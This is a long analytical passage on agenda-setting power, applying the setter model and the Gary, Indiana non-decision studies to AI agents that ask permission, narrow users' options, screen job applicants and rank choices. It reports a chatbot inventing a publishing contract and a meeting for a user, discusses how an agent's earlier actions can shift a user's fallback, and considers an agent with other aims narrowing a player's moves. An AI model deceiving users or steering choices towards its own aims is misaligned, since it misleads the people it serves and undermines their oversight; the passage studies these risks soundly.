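This holds in two simpler cases. In the first, f decreases between 0 and 1, so people who want little change are more common than people who want a lot. In the second, the composer is sufficiently risk-averse. In the first case, suppose the composer removes the options between 0.4 and 0.6. People with ideals from 0.4 to 0.5 drop to 0.4, and people with ideals from 0.5 to 0.6 move up to 0.6. The first group is larger because f is decreasing, so the composer loses on average.

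At the other extreme is no compromise, where the composer offers only its own ideal. This is best if f rises from 0 to 1 and the composer's utility falls in a straight line with distance from its ideal. For such a composer, the exact condition is that F never dips below its tangent at ½:

F(t) ≥ F(½) + f(½)(t − ½) for every t from 0 to 1.

If tiny departures from its ideal barely matter to the composer (u'(1) = 0), it always does better by adding offers slightly below 1 than by offering no compromise.

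Suppose a composer's only goal is the highest average outcome, and the density of people's ideal outcomes falls linearly to zero at 1. Offering the full range gives an average of 0.33, the best single offer (two-thirds) gives 0.30, and offering only 1 gives 0.25. If the density instead rises linearly from zero at 0, offering the full range gives 0.67 and offering only 1 gives 0.75.

So the chooser's privacy can undo most of the composer's power, but the protection is fragile. Full delegation is best for the composer only if the chooser might want no change at all. If the composer is sure that the chooser's ideal is at least 0.2, it does better to leave out everything below 0.4. Kartik and colleagues also show that, when the best menu is a range, a composer that thinks the chooser is more likely to agree with it will offer fewer options, because it has less reason to fear a veto. The protection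 also depends on the composer being able to offer a menu, and an Oregon board that was unsure of its voters could only propose one figure at a time, then try another if it lost.

### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent that asks for approval before each action makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals, like those put to Oregon voters, many times a day. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver is in the Oregon voter's position. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the user's role and can design even a very capable agent to consult the user before every step.

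Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally gave the user one proposal at a time to accept or reject. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asked by default for approval before every file change and every command. If the user says no, the action doesn't run, the files stay as they were, and the agent can suggest something else. This status quo is mild compared with a closed school, so under the setter model the agent would have little power.

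Unlike Oregon's boards, which couldn't change their fallback, an agent can change the user's through its earlier actions. If a program stands at 9 on the earlier scale and the user's ideal is 10, the agent can get approval for 11 at most. But if the user first lets it take half the program apart, on the understanding that it will rebuild it, the program may drop to 2, and the user will then accept anything up to 18. This can happen without bad intent, since many large changes to software go through a stage where nothing works.

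According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of whole plans. Users see a plan before the work has started, when refusing sets them back little, so the setter model would predict more refusals there. But plans are also rarer and more interesting to read, which may matter more.

By comparison, Oregon's voters passed 62 per cent of first proposals and New York's 74 per cent. Some of the 97 per cent may come from users who aren't looking. To test how carefully people check such requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

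The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with files they would hate to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a decision to ask users less often. Still, the setter model assumes that the chooser refuses anything worse than the status quo, and here 86 per cent approved it. Many users have also given up the veto, at least at times. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

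Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the experiment. After a block, the agent usually tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval each time, so it has far more attempts than an Oregon school board had.

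A checker like this restores the veto on actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, but it lets safe, second-rate solutions through and adds no better options. In Kartik and colleagues' model, composers offer a choice because they fear a refusal. An agent that expects approval 97 times in 100 has little such reason to show the user a second option.

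## Air pollution in Gary, Indiana: options that never come up

When Oregon voters rejected a school budget, the vote was recorded, but for many years Gary, Indiana, had no proposal about smoke to reject. The neighbouring steel town of East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to explain the difference in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a book about why many American cities failed to make a political issue of their dirty air.

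### Two steel towns

According to Lukes's account of the study, Crenson first showed that pollution levels and the make-up of the population could not by themselves explain why some cities acted sooner than others. To explain Gary's inaction, he then compared it with East Chicago, which was equally polluted and had a similar population, and found two differences. One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its air pollution law.

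U.S. Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the mill. Crenson argued that the company's reputation alone kept smoke off the agenda for years, because people who might have raised it expected trouble and kept quiet. When campaigners did raise it, the company's executives took no position. One campaigner remembered them nodding sympathetically and agreeing that air pollution was terrible, but doing nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally came up largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and even then, Crenson found, the company influenced the content of the law without taking any action on it.

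In Dahl's terms, East Chicago represents Gary without U.S. Steel's influence. On this reading, the company's reputation delayed a smoke law in Gary by up to 13 years. But the towns differed in their political parties as well as their companies, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which difference mattered.

Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Dirty air was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry stayed silent about it. A strong party usually made the issue less likely too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives the party no favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely. Crenson's explanation was that the party would use it to gain influence with industry. Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party. If the pattern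 from the 51 cities held there, the party should have made the smoke law come sooner, so the company is the more likely cause of the delay.

Issues also crowded each other out. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air. So someone may be able to keep pollution off the agenda just by talking about jobs.

The weak point is the measure of industry's reputation for power. Local leaders may think industry is powerful because they have not seen anyone challenge it, in which case the lack of challenges causes the reputation. A reputation can also be wrong. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, cites a study of Seattle that used people's reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law but were afraid to support it publicly, and the proposal lost.

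### Whether Gary wanted a smoke law

Lukes thought Gary was an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that being poisoned is bad for people, and residents with a real choice and fuller information would very probably have preferred clean air, as long as they kept their jobs. Baldwin objects that Lukes's condition about jobs "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker wants both wages and clean lungs, and may have put up with smoke for the wages.

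The size of the chooser's loss depends on the same point. If a smoke law would have closed the mill, not raising the issue may have been the best feasible option for many residents, in which case they lost nothing. If the mill would have stayed open, they breathed smoke for 13 years longer than they needed to.

Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, found the same worry in Gary's City Hall a few years later, when the issue was water pollution. Officials had an unspoken fear of any controversy with U.S. Steel, mainly because pressure might drive the company away. Greer thought the fear had some basis, since the cost of pollution equipment in older mills often influences which mills companies close.

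U.S. Steel's managers had not threatened to leave, so nobody could be sure how the company would react. Bachrach and Baratz used the term "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where a person gives way to what they think someone else wants, then learns that they misread the other's wishes or that no punishment was coming. If this happened in Gary, the town went without cleaner air for years because of a threat that did not exist. That possibility also makes it doubtful that U.S. Steel exercised power by their 1963 definition, which requires that the weaker side knows what the stronger side expects and that the stronger side can threaten a penalty.

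Greer's study also allows a comparison between air and water pollution in Gary. U.S. Steel's Gary Works discharged over 600 million gallons of water a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, with about a ton of cyanide in it. Yet water pollution wasn't a public issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. He promised a local law against it and won, but never introduced one, although the city made serious efforts to reduce the same mill's smoke. Fear of U.S. Steel can't explain this difference, because it applied to both. Greer's other reasons explain it better. The currents carried the mill's waste away from Gary's water intake and towards Chicago's, and the town's environmental campaigners were busy with air pollution.

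### Ways to keep an issue from coming up

Bachrach and Baratz did their own fieldwork on the politics of poverty and race in Baltimore and published it in *Power and Poverty* (1970). They now defined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, even if nobody has voiced the challenge yet.

The crudest way to keep an issue off the agenda is force. Short of that, officials can threaten people who raise the issue, or co-opt them with a committee seat and some of its prestige. They can also use the rules, for example by sending a demand to a committee for long study or ruling that it came through the wrong channel, and they can write new rules if the old ones don't stop it. Often they don't need to act, because people who expect to lose or fear punishment don't raise the issue. The encyclopedia article *Nondecision Making* lists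 this restraint, along with force, as a form of non-decision-making.

The Baltimore examples that Wolfinger picks out are less dramatic. They include conservative appointments to the city's boards and commissions, liberal majorities on its task forces, and support for racial integration from the city's most important business association. Bachrach and Baratz thought the association's support helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart, and so weakened the militants.

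### The case against non-decisions

Nelson Polsby, the pluralist who had complained about "false consciousness", asked how a researcher could choose which non-events to study. On any day a town fails to do countless things, and most of them mean nothing. A researcher who picks one and calls it a victory for the powerful has assumed what the study was supposed to show.

Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, invoked the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. A theory that U.S. Steel ran Gary risks breaking this rule. If the company wins a public fight, the theory looks right. If there is no fight, a defender of the theory can say the company prevented one. If the company loses, the defender can say the issue was "safe," meaning that losing would not seriously hurt the company.

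Merelman also held that past and present displays of power are the best guide to what people now expect. This conflicts directly with Crenson's view that a "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough. Crenson has a fair answer in Gary, where U.S. Steel had built the town and employed much of it, so people didn't need to see the company punish a critic to know what it could take away.

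Wolfinger objected that the idea rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life, that it needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data don't show who has power. He was hardest on the Baltimore book. Its definition seemed to mean that officials make a non-decision every time they win, and its examples included both conservative appointments and liberal majorities. Bachrach and Baratz had advised researchers to study the views of everyone concerned and find out who benefits, but in their book they reported neither for Baltimore and hardly mentioned their own survey of residents.

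Wolfinger also pointed to explanations that don't need a powerful composer. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that staying out of a campaign can be rational, since one more supporter will hardly change the result. His argument fits clean air well, because residents who never attend a meeting breathe the same air as the campaigners. It can account for a good deal of silence about pollution, but not for the difference between Gary and East Chicago, because residents of both cities had the same reason to stay out.

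Anticipated reactions can also protect ordinary people. In Springdale, the small town that Bachrach and Baratz used as an example, the village board gave way to organised residents because it feared they would put up rival candidates.

### Three replies and how far they go

The best reply is to compare similar places. Wolfinger himself noted Andrew McFarland's suggestion that such comparisons might identify non-events. East Chicago's law is an answer to Polsby, because it shows that Gary could realistically have had a smoke law in 1949. The comparison of 51 cities is an answer to Merelman, because it would have proved Crenson wrong if cities with powerful industries had taken up the issue of dirty air as readily as the rest.

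But comparing places can reveal an omission only if it didn't happen everywhere. If every steel town had kept quiet, Gary would have looked normal. Comparisons also fail when two causes are each sufficient. Lukes describes two people who each do enough to change a third person's behaviour. Removing either one would leave the result the same, so Dahl's measure gives both a power of zero. Lukes answers that both exercised power even though neither made a difference.

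Michael Parenti, another critic of the pluralists, proposed that researchers also count any widely felt hardship that fails to become an issue because the people who suffer it can't force a confrontation. Gary had such people, including the campaigner who met the nodding executives. Their complaints show that somebody wanted a smoke law, which meets part of Baldwin's objection. But the complaints don't show who blocked the law, and they leave out people who never put their discontent into words. Crenson thought local institutions could cause that silence by keeping a vague discontent from ever becoming a demand.

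The strongest evidence comes from cases where someone acted to block an issue. In 1971 Gary's new health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, asked the state's pollution board to test samples from the Grand Calumet. The board refused because it tested only drinking water for local health departments. Soon afterwards, another steel company hired one of the key officials involved. Bornstein got a search warrant, took the samples himself and sent them to a private laboratory, but neither the state nor the federal authorities acted on the results. He later resigned, partly because he lacked support from City Hall.

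Greer could document each of these steps, so a critic can't call them non-events. But a study limited to steps like these would have found nothing in the 1950s, when nobody was asking for tests and, by Crenson's account, the company's reputation was most effective at keeping pollution off the agenda.

Lukes also suggests watching what people do when the pressure on them lifts, as it did for Czechs in 1968. He accepts that such evidence is indirect and never conclusive. A rule change in one place, such as Oregon's safety net for school budgets, is a more modest version of this test, and its effects are easier to measure.

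### The faces of power applied to AI

U.S. Steel's executives could keep smoke off the agenda without getting involved. An AI system can leave out an option in the course of ordinary work, because a filter removes it, a ranking puts it too low, or the model never produces it. Lazar discusses the most deliberate way of excluding options, "technological management", which is Roger Brownsword's term for steering people by making unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. This can be good. In Meta's virtual world, for example, a four-foot boundary around each user's figure stops others from invading their space.

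When a chatbot refuses a request, the user learns that the option exists and that the system won't provide it, and can go elsewhere. If the system leaves the option off a list of ten, the user has nothing to object to. Lazar also argues that power is more worrying when it covers more people. U.S. Steel's reputation affected one town, but one AI model can leave the same option out of its answers to people in thousands of towns.

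Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI has created a fourth face of power, which they call "pre-emptive power." It belongs to systems that forecast what is likely to happen and act on it early. Such a system determines which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen or which cases come first in an investigator's queue. By the time anyone visibly decides, the system has already screened out or prevented many possible outcomes.

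The paper is conceptual and meant for discussion, and most of its examples look like the second face of power operating faster. A patient missing from the doctor's list, for example, is an option kept off the agenda. Scholars also count the faces differently. Baldwin recounts that some had already credited Michel Foucault with a fourth, and that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. The newer part of the paper's claim concerns systems that act on their forecasts automatically, which leaves a person with no options to choose from and no chance to refuse.

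Their list of questions for leaders, such as who chose the data and who set the threshold for an alert, is more useful. If a hospital's system shows only patients with a predicted risk above 20 per cent, somebody probably picked that number, and a researcher can ask who and why. Non-decisions in software may therefore leave better records than they did in Gary. Bahrami (2025) examines the stories that powerful groups spread, and can spread with AI's help. He places the stories' influence mainly in Lukes's second and third faces of power and thinks it weakens where people demand transparency and measurable effects.

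*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is closer to the third face. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, often irreversible choices that people make knowing what they are giving up. A person can instead drift into a new life through inertia. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting, because they rank the paths and describe some as realistic before the person has worked out what they want. This can happen even when the screen shows plenty of options.

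Ji's first example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet the agent. The chatbot had made up both the contract and the meeting. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. He could prove that the chatbot had offered him an option that didn't exist. It is much harder to show that someone content with a career was steered away from another.

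Merelman's objection applies to Ji's argument too. Ji grants that people may feel no pressure and may be satisfied with a life they drifted into. If neither their complaints nor their regrets are needed as evidence, it is hard to say what would show that a choice was genuine. One of Ji's remedies is more concrete. Institutions would acknowledge and repair the alternatives that people lost when an AI-guided path failed, which requires someone to know what those alternatives were.

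### How to detect what an AI system leaves out

Crenson had to compare Gary with a second town, and no two towns are exactly alike. A tester can give the same AI system the same request hundreds of times and change one detail, so comparison is much stronger for AI than it was for Gary. Grievances are a weaker guide with AI, because Gary's residents could see the smoke, while people who use an AI system don't know what it left out and so have no reason to complain.

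Any list of ten options omits thousands, so Polsby's question about which non-events to count still needs an answer. By the standard of chooser's loss, an omission matters if the chooser, once shown the missing option, would prefer it to the one they took. Testers can check this by showing people the fuller list afterwards and asking whether they would switch.

Comparing lists from several AI systems can reveal missing options. Suppose a town official asks two systems for ways to cut smoke from a mill. The first lists eight, the second lists six, and four appear on both lists, so the official has ten different options. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many options neither system listed. The first system listed four of the second's six options, or two-thirds. If its eight options are also two-thirds of all the options, there are about twelve in total, and about two are missing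 from both lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that the systems miss options independently, which is probably untrue of two models that learned from much the same text. If both gave the same eight answers, the formula would put the total at eight and the number missing at zero, even if both had left out every measure that would cost the mill money. Switching from one to the other would not show a user any new options. This is Lukes's case of two sufficient causes, and each system would score zero on Dahl's measure although the official never saw the option.

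A tester can check whether an AI system leaves out good options by planting one. The tester writes a file of twenty proposals for an official, makes one clearly the best by the official's own stated standards, and counts how often the system shortlists it. Two versions of the file differ only in whether the mill or the state will pay for that proposal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best proposal makes the shortlist in 180 of 200 runs when the state pays and in 120 of 200 when the mill pays. Its chance of appearing falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so Dahl's M is −0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.08. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it would not show that anybody intended it. There might be a defensible reason, such as mills' likely resistance to paying. Even if the proposal appeared in all of 100 runs, the true rate of omission could still be as high as 3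 per cent.

Planting an option tests only for omissions the tester thought of, and it works only when the system selects options from a file. If the system has to come up with the options itself, the tester needs an independent list, perhaps from engineers who have cleaned up other mills. Their list will have gaps too, though probably different ones from the model's.

Asking the system what it left out is less reliable. Bachrach and Baratz expected little from directly questioning the people involved in a non-decision, who might be unaware of it or want to hide it. An AI system can list plausible omissions on request, but the list may be unrelated to why its first answer was short. Its instructions, filters and thresholds are better evidence, if the company will show them. If the gap comes from training, there may be no instruction, filter or threshold responsible for it, and repeated tests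 are then the best evidence available.

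## A wildfire game in which an AI agent narrows the player's moves

People sometimes pick the wrong option, so they can be better off when an AI system leaves some options out. The chooser in the example with options A to E could only lose from a shorter menu, because that chooser knew what every option was worth and never picked the wrong one. The best evidence for a restricted menu comes from *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,600 people played a computer game about a forest fire. The results were published in 2026.

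The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. On every turn the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt. Fire spreads at random to healthy neighbours, more easily where there are more trees. A burning tile that the player ignores burns out after three turns. When nothing is left burning, the score is the number of healthy tiles.

An AI agent trained on 150,000 practice rounds scores each burning tile by how well the rest of the game should go if the player puts that tile out now. The system fades out the low-scoring tiles, and the player has to pick from the others. The agent therefore composes the menu and the player chooses from it, but the player can't reject the whole menu as voters in Oregon could.

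### How the system picks the moves that stay open

The system first rescales the agent's scores so that the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then draws a small random boost, W, and adds it to the score of every move except the best. A move stays open if its boosted score is within a cut-off, ε, of the best score:

score + W ≥ 1 − ε

With a cut-off of 1, the player can choose any move and so plays unaided. Lowering the cut-off to 0 leaves almost no moves except the best one, so the agent in effect plays the game.

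Suppose five tiles are burning, and the agent expects the fire to burn 20 to 30 more, depending on which of the five the player puts out.

| Move | Further tiles the agent expects to lose | Rescaled score | Open at a cut-off of 0.1? | Open at a cut-off of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20.5 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 21.1 | 0.89 | About one time in three | Yes |
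| D | 24.0 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| E | 30.0 | 0.00 | No | No |

C falls just short at the tighter cut-off and needs a boost of at least 0.01, which it gets 32 per cent of the time with the size of boost used in the study. If the agent's estimates are right, a mistake can lose the player at most 1.1 extra tiles at the tighter cut-off, 4 at the looser one and 10 with no restriction.

The boost is meant to make the best cut-off easier to find. Without it, C would be closed at a cut-off of 0.109 and open at 0.111, so a tiny change could suddenly alter the results. With it, C's chance of staying open rises gradually, from 32 per cent at 0.10 to 62 per cent at 0.105 and 100 per cent at 0.11. More generally, Straitouri and colleagues proved that when the cut-off changes, the changes in the probabilities of all the possible menus add up to at most 2√2/(σ√π) times the change in the cut-off, where σ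 sets the size of the boost. This limit does not depend on the number of moves.

This lets a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among options with unknown payoffs, search for the best cut-off. Each trial is one complete game at one cut-off. The algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 into halves and plays a few games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any interval whose average falls too far behind the best, splits each remaining interval in two, and plays four times as many games at each new midpoint. Because neighbouring cut-offs give similar results, a poor result at one midpoint counts against the whole interval around it.

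Straitouri and colleagues ran the search afterwards on the games they had recorded. The search came closer to the best cut-off than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 cut-offs.

### What the players gained

Players with the narrowed menu did best at cut-offs around 0.1, where they did 29.65 per cent better than players on their own and 2.31 per cent better than the AI agent on its own. These percentages measure a reward that is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so for every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the agent lost about 72 and players with the narrowed menu about 70. Players with the narrowed menu also did better than unaided players and the agent at several other cut-offs.

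The agent playing alone would have produced about 94 per cent of the gain, and the player's choices added the rest. The gap between 72 and 70 is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.01). But the researchers chose the best cut-off from the same games they used to measure its advantage, which tends to overstate that advantage.

The best cut-off was also never likely to do worse than the player or the agent alone, because the range runs from unaided play to something very close to the agent's own play. The study's new finding is that the best cut-off lay between these two ends, much nearer the agent's.

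### How a short list can beat both the player and the agent

The player and the agent make different mistakes, and a short list can prevent some of them. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) gives an example with three options, here called A, B and C from best to worst. The agent ranks them C, A, B and the player ranks them B, A, C, so each would choose wrongly alone. If the agent offers its top two, C and A, the player takes A.

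A short list can also lead to a worse choice. If A is the best option, the agent ranks the options A, C, B and the player ranks them B, C, A, then the player picks C from the agent's list of A and C, although the agent alone would have picked A. Donahue and colleagues proved that there are exactly as many harmful cases as helpful ones, so a short list improves on the agent only if the helpful cases are more likely. They found that the helpful cases are more likely when the agent and player are equally accurate, the agent offers two options, and rankings become less likely the more pairs of options they put in the wrong order.

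Suppose each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The player and the agent then each rank A first 57 per cent of the time. If the agent offers its top two and the player independently chooses between them, the player gets A 60 per cent of the time.

The gain depends on that independence. If the player takes the agent's ranking as the truth and adds mistakes of their own, the figure drops to 48 per cent, which is worse than either alone. Donahue and colleagues proved that a player who anchors on the agent this completely always does worse than the agent alone, however long the list is. The wildfire game lowers this risk by showing the player which tiles are open but not how the agent ranked them.

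In the same model, a short list rarely helps when the agent is much more accurate than the person, as the agent was in the wildfire game. But the model's list always has two options, while the wildfire menu can shrink to a single move when the agent rates that move far above the others. The player therefore mostly chooses between moves that the agent rates about equally, where the player's judgement can help without much risk.

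Because the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the cut-off can remove moves that are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose the five moves would lose 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 tiles. Their rescaled scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and a cut-off of 0.1 leaves the player one move, though the worst move would lose only 0.4 tiles more than the best. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that a cut-off that varies with the state of the game might do better than a fixed one.

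### Sets that people may not leave

The idea came from research on image classification. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) gave people a prediction set, a list of the plausible labels for an image, meaning those whose scores from an AI classifier pass a threshold. The designer decides how often the set should contain the right label, say 95 per cent of the time, and sets the threshold by testing the classifier on images whose labels are known. A higher target makes the sets longer and harder to choose from.

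In the study, 2,751 people sorted pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects into 16 categories. Alone, they were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8 per cent. Some people had to answer from the set of labels, while others could also pick "Other" and give a label from outside it. Those who had to stay within the set were more accurate across all the competitive settings.

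This is surprising, because a person who must choose from a set that lacks the right answer is certain to be wrong. The right to overrule the set should help in those cases, but only if people can recognize them. Apparently they couldn't do so often enough, and they gave up right answers that were in the set. In Oregon, the right to refuse protected voters who knew what they wanted, but here the person is looking for a correct answer and is worse at finding it than the machine, so a right to refuse the machine's list lowers accuracy.

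### The cost to the person choosing

The wildfire study recorded moves and scores, but not how players felt about having most moves closed to them. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, measured both performance and feelings. In their study, 274 people watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that got into trouble, for example from strong wind or a low battery. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose among six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions open or greyed out all but four, two or one.

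People with one open action made more correct decisions than any other group, and made them faster. The study's design nearly guaranteed this, because the AI system was simulated and the researchers always left the right action open in the nine videos that counted towards accuracy. People with one button only had to press it in time. A real system would sometimes leave open only a wrong action, and Faas and colleagues warn that people would probably follow it then too.

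People with one open action also felt less autonomous than everyone else, and they found the work less meaningful than people with two or six. On a seven-point scale, the gap in felt autonomy grew from between 0.2 and 0.5 points after the first video to between 0.6 and 0.9 after the ninth, though the task involved only about ten minutes of drone-watching. The groups didn't differ in how much fun they had, but the researchers think a loss of meaning would reduce motivation over months of work.

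Having two actions to choose from was enough to avoid most of this. People with two, four and six actions didn't differ reliably in overall accuracy or in how free they felt. The wildfire system could therefore keep at least two moves open whenever the second-best is close to the best, with little loss in performance. But adding a second option also gives a composer an easy way to make people feel free. Faas and colleagues warn about "pseudo-choices" that change nothing important. A filler option that nobody would take is one of these, although it might not work so well if it's obviously useless.

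Among people who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the scale. Autonomy might make people try harder, but it is equally possible that people who keep saving the drone feel more in control, since everyone learned after each video whether their choice had worked.

### When the composer wants something else

The agent and the player in the wildfire game have the same goal, because Straitouri and colleagues trained the agent to lose as few tiles as possible and players score by the same measure. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the model of Donahue and colleagues to an agent whose ranking differs from the chooser's.

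The table continues the example with three options, of which the agent shows two. The player values only A but still makes mistakes. The agent follows the ranking in the first column, also with random mistakes.

| The agent's own ranking | How often the player gets A |
|---|---|
| No agent (the player chooses alone) | 57% |
| A, B, C | 60% |
| A, C, B | 63% |
| B, A, C | 49% |
| B, C, A | 30% |

An agent that disagrees with the player about B and C helps slightly more than one that agrees about everything, because it tends to show A next to C, and the player is less likely to confuse A with C than with B. Song and colleagues proved that, if only the best option is worth anything to the chooser, the ideal agent ranks that option first and the others in the reverse of the chooser's order. They therefore suggest that designers should not always try to match an assistant's preferences to the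 user's.

But an agent that prefers B to A leaves the player worse off than no agent, even though it still ranks A second. Song and colleagues proved that ranking the chooser's favourite option any lower than first always does harm in their model. Swapping two lower options that still have some value to the chooser can also do harm, if the chooser is very inaccurate or if both options are nearly as good as the favourite. So a restricted menu can help a chooser who makes mistakes, but the help depends largely on whether the composer and the chooser agree about which option is best.

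Tuning the cut-off by the player's score can protect the player from an agent with other aims. Suppose the wildfire agent mainly tried to save the trees next to a sawmill. If the bandit algorithm still chose cut-offs by the player's score, it would favor loose ones and might settle on 1, which leaves every move open. The player would then do no worse on average than without the agent. If the algorithm used the agent's score instead, it would tend to narrow the player's options until the player could no longer interfere with the agent's aim. A shop that tunes its recommendations by its own profits is like this second case.

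Even a menu optimised for the choosers' own score benefits them only on average. If 99 per cent of people want one thing and 1 per cent want the opposite, the menu that does best overall can leave the minority worse off than no menu. Song and colleagues simulated restaurant menus that offered three of five kinds of sushi, using real rankings from about 5,000 people and adding simulated mistakes. Beyond a certain point, the better people were at recognising what they liked, the fewer of them gained from a fixed menu. Occasionally swapping in another item can help, because people who love it will usually spot it and the others can ignore it.

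### When nobody can score the moves

All of these methods need a way to score results. Prediction sets need images with known labels, and the classifier in the study used 120 of them to set its threshold. The wildfire study needed 400 games for each cut-off it tried, and 16,000 in all. A fire service can't repeat a real fire to test cut-offs, and if it used a simulator, the menu would be only as good as the simulator's model of how fires spread. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a toy game and that other tasks might give different results.

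People already choose from AI-written options in work that has no such score. In a survey reported in *Atria Dawn* (2026), AI proposed the option and a person selected it in 55.4 per cent of decisions about methods on AI-assisted projects. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* draws on interviews with senior leaders, not scored outcomes, to describe company systems that change the options managers see. The managers may well be making better decisions, but interviews can't show whether the range of options was too narrow.

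Without a score, a designer could still show people the full menu in a random tenth of decisions and count how often they choose an option the narrowed menu would have hidden. That would measure how much the menu changes choices, but not whether the change is good. In the wildfire game, unaided players who strayed from the agent's preferred moves mostly did worse. A count of their choices would not distinguish the game's menu from one that kept people from what they wanted.

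## Hiring software that screens applicants before a recruiter looks

An employer that uses software to shortlist applicants has no score like the wildfire game's, because it never learns how the people it turned down would have done in the job. The options here are also people, unlike the tiles that the system fades out in the game, so an applicant who misses the shortlist loses a chance of work even if the employer fills the post just as well with someone else.

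### From 500 applicants to a list of 20

Suppose a hospital advertises a job and 500 people apply. The software first parses each résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and licences. It then filters out people who lack something the job requires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, lists work permits, location, salary and minimum qualifications as typical filters. It recommends keeping these filters separate from the overall score, so that staff can see each one and know who may override it. A parsing mistake can also make an applicant fail a filter she should pass. For example, the software may record that she lacks a required licence because her résumé calls it by an unusual name.

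The software then scores the remaining applicants by how well they match the job, ranks them, and drops everyone below a cut-off. The recruiter sees the top 20 and has time to interview five. The figures in the table are invented, and a "good" applicant is one the recruiter would want to interview after reading the whole application.

| Where the applicant ends up | Applicants | Good applicants |
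|---|---|---|
| On the list of 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Above the cut-off, on later pages | 120 | 15 |
| Below the cut-off | 240 | 20 |
| Removed by a filter | 120 | 5 |

The 360 people in the last two rows, 25 of whom are good, have no chance with a recruiter who works from the software's ranking, however careful the recruiter is. The 120 people on later pages have a chance only if the recruiter keeps scrolling.

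An applicant's chance of an interview is the chance of reaching the list multiplied by the chance that the recruiter then picks them. Ten of the 50 good applicants, or 20 per cent, reach the list. If the recruiter interviews five of those ten, a good applicant's chance of an interview is 10 per cent. Even if the recruiter interviewed all ten, it would be only 20 per cent.

This effect is exclusion, and it is a non-decision like those in Gary, because nobody at the hospital considers the missing applicants. The software can also influence the recruiter's choice among the 20, for example by marking some as a "strong match". Suppose it marks five people, and three of them are good. A recruiter who reads all 20 applications can interview five good applicants, while one who goes by the marks interviews only three. This effect is following. The recruiter could resist it, because the other good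 applicants are also on the list.

The hospital needs five good people to interview and has ten on the list, so it loses nothing by excluding the other 480 applicants unless someone better is among them. Most of the harm falls on the 25 good applicants whom the recruiter never sees, so chooser's loss, the measure used for the earlier cases, misses it.

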